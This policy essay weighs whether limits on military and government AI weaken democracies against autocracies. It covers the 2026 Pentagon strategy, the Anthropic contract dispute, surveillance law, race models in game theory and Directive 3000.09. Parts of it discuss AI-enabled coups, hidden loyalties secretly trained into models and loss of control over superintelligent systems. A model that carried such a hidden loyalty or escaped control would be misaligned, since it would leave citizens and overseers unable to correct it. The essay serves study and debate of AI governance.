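# Do limits on government and military AI use handicap democracies against autocracies?

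## The objection and the limits it is aimed at

Democracies restrict what their own soldiers, police and spies may do. Statutes and treaties limit whom soldiers may attack, judges decide when an agency may search someone's records, and legislators can require officials to explain their actions afterwards. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in war, policing and intelligence, and many people want to restrict that too. A *limit on use* is a law, policy, institutional check or contract term that forbids a state use of AI or sets conditions on it. Examples include a rule that an officer must approve each strike an AI system proposes, and an AI developer's contract that bars a government from using its model to track the country's own citizens.

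The *handicap objection* holds that limits on government and military AI weaken democracies against autocracies that face no such limits. The objection is to *one-sided limits*, which only one rival observes. American officials currently press it hardest, usually with China in mind.

### The case for speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the renamed US defence department, sent senior commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.) Three days later, in the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he complained of running "a peacetime science fair" while potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race".

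Hegseth also issued orders. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He told procurement officials to add an "any lawful use" clause to AI contracts within 180 days, which would let the government use a model for any legal purpose without further limits from the vendor. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible blockers.

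According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave concrete examples in a March 2026 podcast interview. In one example, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator may not be able to make out the target by eye. An *autonomous weapon*, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, might be able to, and the risk would be low because the interception happens in space. In another, a laser could shoot down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and Michael asked who could oppose that.

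Together, these remarks make a serious argument. When machines fight machines, a side that waits for a human decision may lose before the human decides. A military that takes a year to approve what its enemy fields in a month will fight with older tools. Nobody can predict every use that will matter, so a limit that looks harmless now may later forbid a decisive one. A rival that is no better at AI could still gain an advantage by being more willing to use it. A democracy that lost the war would also lose whatever freedoms the limits protected.

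By Michael's own account, Anthropic, the AI company whose terms he was fighting, offered exceptions for the missile case and for drone swarms. He rejected this approach because, he said, "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. That is a good argument against a fixed list written by a vendor, but it does not show that Anthropic's terms would have stopped the military from responding to a missile. Anthropic disputed parts of Michael's account and replied that today's leading AI systems are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons. If so, the capability the military would give up does not yet exist.

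### Three kinds of limit

Michael's complaint was about a *company refusal*, in which an AI developer refuses, by contract or by how it trains its model, to serve a particular government use. Anthropic had refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded with a *supply-chain risk designation*, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can exclude the supplier from defence contracts. A federal appeals court denied Anthropic's petitions for review on 25 September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

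The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, backed the government in that court. Its chief legal affairs officer, Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026), said in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that operational control cannot rest with "a private permission structure". Her colleague Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to a company that embeds itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

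O'Neill and Thayer argue that officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war, and they warn that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk in the field even if it means no harm. Neither bases the case on what a rival does. Congress could fully satisfy their demand for accountability by forbidding the same two uses itself. Their point becomes a handicap objection only if the refused use matters against a rival and nobody else will supply it. Michael himself said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's terms, but switching takes time. President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's model because it was so deeply embedded in classified systems.

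Restrictions on armed forces and security services differ from other limits because the state imposes them on itself. Military restrictions include human approval of strikes and testing before use. For the security services, the argument is older than current AI and has centred on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies spy on foreigners abroad. The FBI also searches the collected material for information on Americans without a warrant. In December 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told senators that stripping the bureau of this power would be "a form of unilateral disarmament", AFP reported. According to Roll Call's *FBI director warns senators on surveillance reauthorization* (2023), the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office added that a warrant requirement would "severely undercut" its use against terrorism and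 hacking. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the loss or reduction of the Section 702 authority would "degrade our worldwide combat lethality", in a statement reproduced in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026).

People in this debate often treat conditions on a power as if they meant losing it. The line "Adversaries don't pause", from an article in The Cipher Brief, is a reason to continue surveillance under Section 702, but not to exempt it from warrants. The same article concedes that the FBI's earlier searches were unacceptable. The effects of losing the power entirely are still untested. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but *Security Without a Blank Check*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that court certifications keep the surveillance lawful until March 2027.

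Another set of limits covers executive use of AI. These rules govern what a president or prime minister, and the officials under them, may do with AI at home, and who oversees them. The handicap objection applies to these limits only indirectly, because a government does not need software for pursuing its domestic opposition in order to deter China. Such limits could still weaken a country abroad if they slowed the adoption of systems used both at home and against foreign rivals, or if they divided a command that works better when unified.

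### Why people want them

Some of the reasons for limits are familiar privacy concerns. In April 2026 a member of Congress said, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record (2026), that the FBI, the Pentagon and immigration agencies can buy Americans' location data from brokers without the warrant they would need to compel companies to hand it over. The member added that the court overseeing Section 702 had found major compliance problems that March. Such data used to be hard to exploit in bulk because people had to read it, but AI can now do that. Buying the data is also legal, so an "any lawful use" clause does not prevent it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended his company's refusals on roughly this ground, telling CBS News that the law has not "caught up", as Pirate Wires reported.

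A more far-reaching reason is the risk of an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse, stall or alert someone outside. An AI system that did their work and obeyed one person would remove that check.

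"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly insist that military and government AI put the leader's orders first. Someone inside an AI company, most likely its chief executive, could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the models it helps to build. Or a handful of people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else. All three scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, well beyond anything available when the paper was published in April 2025.

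In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the interviewer Daniel Filan that soldiers in a coup tend to side with whoever they expect to win, an idea he took from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Plotters could therefore succeed with a tenth of the forces if the rest did nothing. He argued that American troops' loyalty to the Constitution now makes it very hard for a president to enlist them in a coup. But current law might well permit robots programmed simply to obey the commander-in-chief. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up".

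South Korea offers a recent example of the human check. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, various commanders refused orders during the crisis. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says they probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The National Assembly also resisted, voting the decree down within hours. Still, people understandably worry about a force with no such commanders.

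The officials cite rivalry between states as the reason to drop limits, but Davidson and his co-authors see it as a cause of the danger, because a government under threat from abroad may rush autonomous forces into service before anyone has settled whom they obey when the head of state's orders conflict with the law.

### The checks on offer

Proposals have become more specific since 2025. Two of them would mostly produce evidence for later use. Under the first, agencies would log their use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records, and software would flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. Under the second, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would get the capacity to examine AI in national security work. AI systems are easier to check than human staff in this respect, according to the later Forethought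 article, because they create records automatically and other systems can search them. Neither proposal need delay firing a weapon, but both raise problems of secrecy and staffing.

Other proposals act on the order itself. One would require several officials to approve an instruction to a large group of autonomous weapons before it takes effect. Another would cap how much autonomous force any one human can command; in Forethought's 2025 version, a general could move large numbers of machines only through human subordinates. Geofencing would confine a weapon to a set area, which could prevent its use against people at home. The same 2025 publication suggested, more tentatively, a strict ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, while still allowing them to fire on foreign invaders. Such a ban would sacrifice almost no military capability in a war overseas. Requiring approval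 from several officials is harder to reconcile with Michael's 90 seconds, unless they can approve responses to a whole class of threats in advance.

The last limit is to train AI to follow the law, so that it would refuse an unlawful order much as a conscientious officer would. Nobody has settled which laws it should follow or what it should do when two branches of government disagree about them. Filan raised the concern that machines that always enforce the law might make a state too rigid. The United States, for example, began with an illegal act of secession. Davidson agreed that the danger was real.

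People who propose these checks acknowledge their drawbacks. Forethought wrote in 2025 that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would make them easier for a would-be autocrat to sweep away. In a footnote to a later article, it largely concedes the handicap objection, saying that some rules may slow adoption and that "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." The article therefore favours safeguards that do not significantly erode capability. When Filan asked, Davidson even allowed that a country might pursue its own interests more effectively after an AI-enabled coup than before it. Both sides agree that limits that reduce productivity or capability need a strong justification. They disagree about which limits do so, which is partly a question of fact.

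### What has to be true

The handicap objection defeats a particular limit only if five things hold.

1. The limit is *binding*: it stops the state from doing something it could and otherwise would do. A ban on a weapon that does not yet work costs nothing for now. A company refusal costs little if a competitor sells an equivalent model on easier terms.

2. The rival has no equivalent limit or obstacle. The obstacle need not be a law. Autocrats often practise *coup-proofing*, measures that keep the army from overthrowing them at some cost to its fighting ability, and a ruler who distrusts generals may distrust autonomous weapons as well. On the other hand, Western companies cannot count on holding China back by refusing to sell. Davidson expects that to buy only time, because China will build its own systems.

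3. The forgone use matters in the rivalry. Missile defence obviously does. Bulk analysis of Americans' location data is a weaker candidate, although Wray would answer that foreign terrorist groups direct operatives inside the United States.

4. No gain offsets the loss. A limit may prevent errors that waste munitions and kill the wrong people, or keep allies, recruits and voters on side, or lower the risk of a coup. It may also serve as a *credible commitment*, a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept, and that can be worth something in a negotiation.

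5. No cheaper limit would do the same job. If a log and an audit deter an abuse as well as a ban does, the objection tells against the ban and leaves the log alone. A limit that binds both rivals might be cheaper still, provided that *verification* is possible, meaning that each side has some way to check that the other is keeping it.

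## Models of one-sided and mutual limits

A limit on AI use can weaken a state abroad but protect it at home, and whether it is worth keeping may depend on what the rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out which effect matters more.

### A game for two states

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to keep or drop the same limit on military AI. A state gains *g* if it is the only one without the limit and loses *l* if it is the only one with it. Dropping the limit also causes harm at home, *c*, from accidents, abuse of citizens and a higher risk of a coup. If both states keep the limit, each scores 0. If only one drops it, that state scores *g* − *c* and the other scores −*l*. If both drop it, neither gains an edge and each scores −*c*.

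If its rival keeps the limit, a state should keep it too when *c* is greater than *g*, because 0 is then better than *g* − *c*. If its rival drops the limit, the state should still keep it when *c* is greater than *l*, because −*l* is then better than −*c*. These two comparisons give four possible cases, shown here with illustrative numbers.

| Case | *g* | *l* | *c* | Both keep | Drop alone | Keep alone | Both drop |
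|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Assurance game | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Worth keeping alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by dropping the limit whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and score −2, though each would have scored 0 if both had kept it. A state that kept the limit alone would score −3, which is the disadvantage the handicap objection predicts.

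In the assurance game, each state wants to keep the limit if the other does and to drop it if the other does. If a state thinks its rival will keep the limit with probability *q*, it should keep it too when the home cost *c* is greater than *qg* + (1 − *q*)*l*. With the numbers in the table, *q* must be above one half. If the home cost rises to 2.5, *q* only has to be above one quarter.

When *g* and *l* are both 1, a state does better to keep the limit even if its rival drops it. It scores −1 instead of 0, but would score −2 if it dropped the limit too. This is the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other. Each state would like to be the only one to drop the limit, but would rather keep it alone than have both drop it.

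These cases give both states the same numbers, but the handicap objection assumes that the numbers differ. An autocrat may not count the abuse of citizens as a harm, and may even want tools for it. A ruler with a home cost of zero drops the limit whatever the democracy does. The democracy's *g* then doesn't matter, because the democracy can't be the only state without the limit. It has to compare *l* with *c*, and the objection succeeds only if *l* is larger. Hegseth made that claim for military AI as a whole when he put the risks of slowness above the risks of imperfect alignment in his memo. But *l* and *c* depend on the limit. Their values for waiving approval of a missile interception are very different from those for waiving approval of a strike on a house.

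The game allows only two options, but a state could also replace a ban with an audit that lowers *c* and adds little to *l*. It treats the state as one person, but a leader who hoped to profit from abuse would not bear the home cost and might drop a limit that the country ought to keep. Each side chooses once, knows all the numbers and cannot retaliate. The game also assumes that the costs of dropping a limit fall only on the state that drops it, which would be false if an accident started a war.

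### When both sides bear the danger

Most published models concern a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work, and treat the danger as shared. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by an amount representing catastrophe, here called *d*.

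The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *d*, and otherwise a coordination game with the same structure as the assurance game. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, it is a prisoner's dilemma when the catastrophe loss *d* is below 2. Holding back alone is never the best choice in this model, however large *d* is, because once the rival has accelerated, a country suffers *d* whatever it does, and accelerating too improves its chance of winning.

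That conclusion depends on who is harmed. A country that keeps its army under several officials' control avoids some of its own coup risk even if its rival does not do the same. The RAND model's pessimistic conclusion about holding back alone therefore should not carry over to limits meant mainly to prevent abuse at home.

Other models assume the prisoner's dilemma from the start. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) scores each country by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses for safety necessarily falls behind in security. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI is a later one, but the formula has no term for accidents or abuse, which amounts to setting *c* at zero. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in such games, includes a scenario about autonomous weapons in which a defence minister's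 worst outcome is to accept limits while the rival secretly accelerates. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit. The scenario stipulates its payoffs, so it is not evidence that real autonomous weapons produce the same ones.

Mutual restraint is easier to sustain when countries choose repeatedly. In a version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Restraint can then last if a breakthrough in any one round is unlikely and, until one comes, both countries benefit more from steady development than from racing. This version fits ordinary military AI better than the single race does, since armies buy and update it for years with no endpoint. The threat works only if each country can find out what the other is doing.

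### The racing model

RAND's game has a fixed penalty for haste, but an older model lets each competitor decide how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

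Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts safety until the added risk of a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. Teams cut more when enmity is greater and less when μ is larger, because skill then matters more than recklessness. When μ is close to zero, no team takes any precautions.

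Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and μ equal to 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless team usually wins only if both are weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. Halving the enmity in that case lowers the risk of disaster from 42 to about 23 per cent.

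The safety level corresponds to rules that delay a system's use, such as compulsory testing, but not to a warrant requirement for reading citizens' messages, which need not slow development. For testing rules, the model supports part of the handicap objection, because a careful team can lose to a less capable one that takes more risks. The model also shows what happens when every team acts on the fear of losing.

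Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected to the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their model includes luck and varies how decisive a small lead is. When a lead counts for little, states have less reason to give up safety for it. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, because a state that can see it is far behind may stop competing. The earlier warning about information holds only in highly decisive races. They expect such races late in a technology's development or when the technology builds on an existing one.

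Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also do damage. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American total was over 1,000. Officials who assume that China faces no obstacles in military AI could similarly overestimate a rival, though officials could also underestimate China.

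The same article also considers regime type, and assumes that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do because they tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In the model, a democracy facing an autocracy that cuts corners chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. The handicap objection describes this pressure, and in the model it is rational to give way to it. But the result follows from an assumption about regimes, not from observations of AI programmes, and it does not show how much safety a government should give up.

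Experiments offer a partial check on these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race that lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. The players were not governments, but the result suggests that a competitor's position in a race can matter as well as the size of the risk.

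### The Manhattan Trap

Some people want the United States to use a programme like the one that built the atomic bomb to race for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind this proposal: that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

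If a nuclear-armed rival expected such an advantage, it would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, its builders could lose control of a system able to defeat the armies of great powers, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup far more likely, so a democracy that won the race could still lose the freedoms it was trying to protect.

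Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, their name for the assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than one chance in nine that its rival will. That is why they say checks on an agreement need not be perfect.

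They also describe the opposite case, in which American leaders build ASI. Suppose the leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, they will build it. The trap applies only to states that have some hope of mutual restraint.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this objection. If the catastrophe would hit both sides whoever won, it cancels out of each side's decision, leaving only the fear of coming second. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls the result a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear each other's success more. This reasoning holds when somebody is certain to build the system anyway. If the rival would hold back, starting the race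 creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so that danger should count in the decision.

The appeal of racing also depends on how bad defeat would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that its model unrealistically treats domination by a rival as no better than nuclear war or human disempowerment by AI. States would probably rather submit to other humans than have AI destroy them. Correcting the model could make racing somewhat more attractive when the chance of catastrophe is low, because losing the race would no longer be the worst result.

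*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the probability of catastrophe above which mutual restraint becomes stable. This threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect the threshold, just as *l* does not affect whether a state should keep a limit that its rival is keeping. A commenter replied that leaders might value winning far more than these ratios suggest, for instance if they expected ASI to save them from dying of old age.

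The prediction of war is also open to doubt. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons to deter an attack on their data centres. Either country might still risk an attack if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The two sides may also be unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) distinguishes a leader, which is far enough ahead to pause, from a laggard, which has more reason to cut corners.

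The argument gives little help in judging most limits on government and military AI, such as a rule that an officer must approve each strike, and this is a bigger problem than any of these objections. No one is likely to start a war because a rival has adopted a faster targeting tool. *The Manhattan Trap* describes extreme dangers because it assumes an extreme advantage. Without that advantage, the reason to race and most of the reason not to race both become weaker. Katzke and Futerman themselves think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian systems are so hard to tell apart.

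Still, the fact that everyone is racing does not prove that racing benefits them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing companies. In a large enough market, the modeled firms race for AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Devices that let competitors commit to a safer course can improve the outcome in some settings.

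### Promises a rival can believe

The effect of a promise depends on the game. In an assurance game, a state that convinces its rival it will keep a limit gives the rival a reason to keep it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise only lets the rival drop the limit safely. A promise to keep the limit as long as the rival does works better. In the table's example, the rival would then score 0 by keeping the limit and −2 by dropping it. Even this may fail with an autocrat who has no home cost and would score 0 either way.

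Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined whether the United States could convince its adversaries beforehand that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage would let it get its way over every rival indefinitely. If adversaries were not convinced, they might attack while they still could. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but adversaries may fear it anyway.

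One method is *tying hands*, which means attaching a penalty to breaking a promise. The penalty is usually an *audience cost*, the damage to a leader's reputation, at home or abroad, from going back on a public commitment. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. For example, if domination were worth 10 and the penalty were 3, an aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it for a net gain of 7. A large enough penalty restrains even an aggressive government, so the adversary doesn't need to know whether it is facing one.

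*Sunk costs* are costs a state pays up front, whatever it does later. A state can show determination this way, for example by mobilising its troops, but these costs are weak evidence of restraint. An aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early attack, because it hopes to dominate its rivals later, so it will pay whatever a peaceful state would to look harmless.

Two further difficulties affect nearly every promise of this kind. The first is what Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*, in which a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second is the *type-shift problem*, in which a government's intentions can change. An adversary will refrain from war only if the chance of a change for the worse, multiplied by the harm of being dominated, is no greater than the harm of war. If the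 harm of war is 2 and the harm of domination is 10, the adversary can tolerate at most a 20 per cent chance. This problem is especially visible in a democracy because elections can bring in a president who does not share the intentions of the one who made the promise.

The task is easier if the adversary doubts that the United States will ever gain such an advantage. If it sees only a 30 per cent chance of that, even a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then turn aggressive makes the overall chance 15 per cent, which is below the limit. Modest measures could matter in such conditions.

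One reply to the handicap objection is that domestic checks give democracies an advantage in making credible promises, because courts, legislatures and voters can punish a leader who breaks one. This reply has some merit. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment from which Takei (2025) concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. They also propose stronger congressional control over decisions to strike first, which would give opponents a chance to object and would make breaking a commitment more damaging.

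But they doubt that these costs would be enough on their own. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Existing checks are also weaker than they look. The executive branch argued that its air strikes in Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" under the law that limits military action without Congress's approval, and the Trump administration held that it needed no such approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. Exceptions to the rules on covert action could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. One proposed reform covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a quick attack by autonomous weapons.

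To reassure a rival, a check must also be visible to it and matter to it. A secret audit may prevent abuse at home, but it cannot reassure Beijing. Nor can a warrant requirement that protects Americans but not foreigners. A limit in a statute should be more convincing than one in a departmental policy, which Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive. Even a visible limit can backfire. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons to show restraint, others might infer that it had discovered something new and speed up their own programmes.

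The reply is therefore plausible for some limits, such as a statute against striking first, but weak for many others. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could make its promises credible, but they provide no evidence that democracies keep their promises more reliably than autocracies.

A state may find it easier to convince allies than adversaries that it will keep its limits on military AI. States can enforce promises when they expect to deal with each other again, and an ally can respond to a broken promise by withholding intelligence or refusing the use of its bases. The promises are also smaller. To trust that American forces will keep human approval for strikes in a joint operation, an ally need only believe that the United States would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain from the time saved.

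## Written rules on military AI in the United States, Europe, China and Russia

The handicap objection rests on the assumption that democracies have restricted their own use of AI and autocracies have not. The published rules provide a partial check on that assumption. Some forbid a use of AI, some set conditions on it, and some only give advice. Even a prohibition may not change what a state does, because the state may never have meant to do what it forbids.

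### Law that applies to every army

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. It also requires commanders to take feasible precautions. These rules are older than AI and apply to any weapon. They allow an army to use an autonomous weapon only in circumstances where the weapon can meet them.

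On paper, this law is slightly stricter for China and Russia than for the United States. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to check whether using a new weapon would be illegal. China and Russia have joined the Protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and reviews its weapons under its own policy instead.

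Enforcement is much less equal. The United States, China and Russia do not belong to the International Criminal Court, so each is mostly left to enforce the law on its own forces. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian military figures over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, and Russia has surrendered none of them. American commanders have more to fear from prosecutors, reporters and legislators at home than Chinese or Russian commanders do, so the same law probably restrains them more. This supports, up to a point, the objection that limits handicap democracies. But few people who raise it want permission to break the law of war, and the clause Hegseth ordered into AI contracts covers "any lawful use".

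### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2012. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The phrase does not mean that a person must approve every shot, though many people read it that way. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a congressional researcher, Kelley Sayler, who reads the phrase as requiring human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer could meet that requirement by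 studying an area and deciding to send in a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive does not define "appropriate", which is one of the complaints in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

The more demanding part is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries (for policy and for research) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins. The weapon needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. They also check that it has been tested realistically against an enemy who tries to fool it and that it has had a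 legal review.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, from senior review. It also exempts autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, if they defend a base, a crewed vehicle or a deployed drone against incoming objects. It does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed systems. It probably does not cover software that recommends targets to a headquarters either, unless the software forms part of a weapon.

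The anti-drone laser that Emil Michael describes fits the exemption for base defence almost exactly, as long as someone can switch it off. His weapon for intercepting hypersonic missiles in space might need the full review, since the exemption covers only local defence. But officials would carry out that review before the weapon was developed and again before it was fielded, not during the 90 seconds in which it had to fire.

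The directive could therefore slow US weapons development, though the public evidence is thin. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or officials had waived the review for any that did. A third explanation is that engineers avoided designs that would trigger the review, in which case the directive would have limited development without this appearing in the records. This is plausible because CSIS called the review "incredibly rigorous", but nobody has shown that it is true.

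The Pentagon alone enforces the directive, and no court oversees the reviews. In cases of "urgent military need", any reviewing official can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and for designs that allow human judgement. But the department also wrote those requirements and can rewrite or rescind them without asking Congress.

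### The 2026 strategy and the defence acts

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention Directive 3000.09, but it orders the department's chief AI office to align all existing AI policy with the new approach. The Barrier Removal Board may also have authority over the directive, because it is not a statute. The strategy also pushes commanders to adopt AI. Budget officials must review funding for any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI and autonomy, and the AI office must rank projects by speed and impact.

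Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the Department of War's strategy rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose vendors restrict lawful military uses. This wording is narrower than Defense One (2026) suggested when it reported that the strategy treats "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as "blockers" to remove. The strategy does not repeal the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which require its AI to be traceable, reliable and possible to switch off, and which Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons. But the strategy itself puts almost no limits on what soldiers may do with AI, and its purpose is to remove such limits.

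In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump then gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive itself and told him to review it annually after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so a newer version may already have replaced the 2023 text. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update might radically change the American approach. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by early December its planners had near-term deadlines for setting it up.

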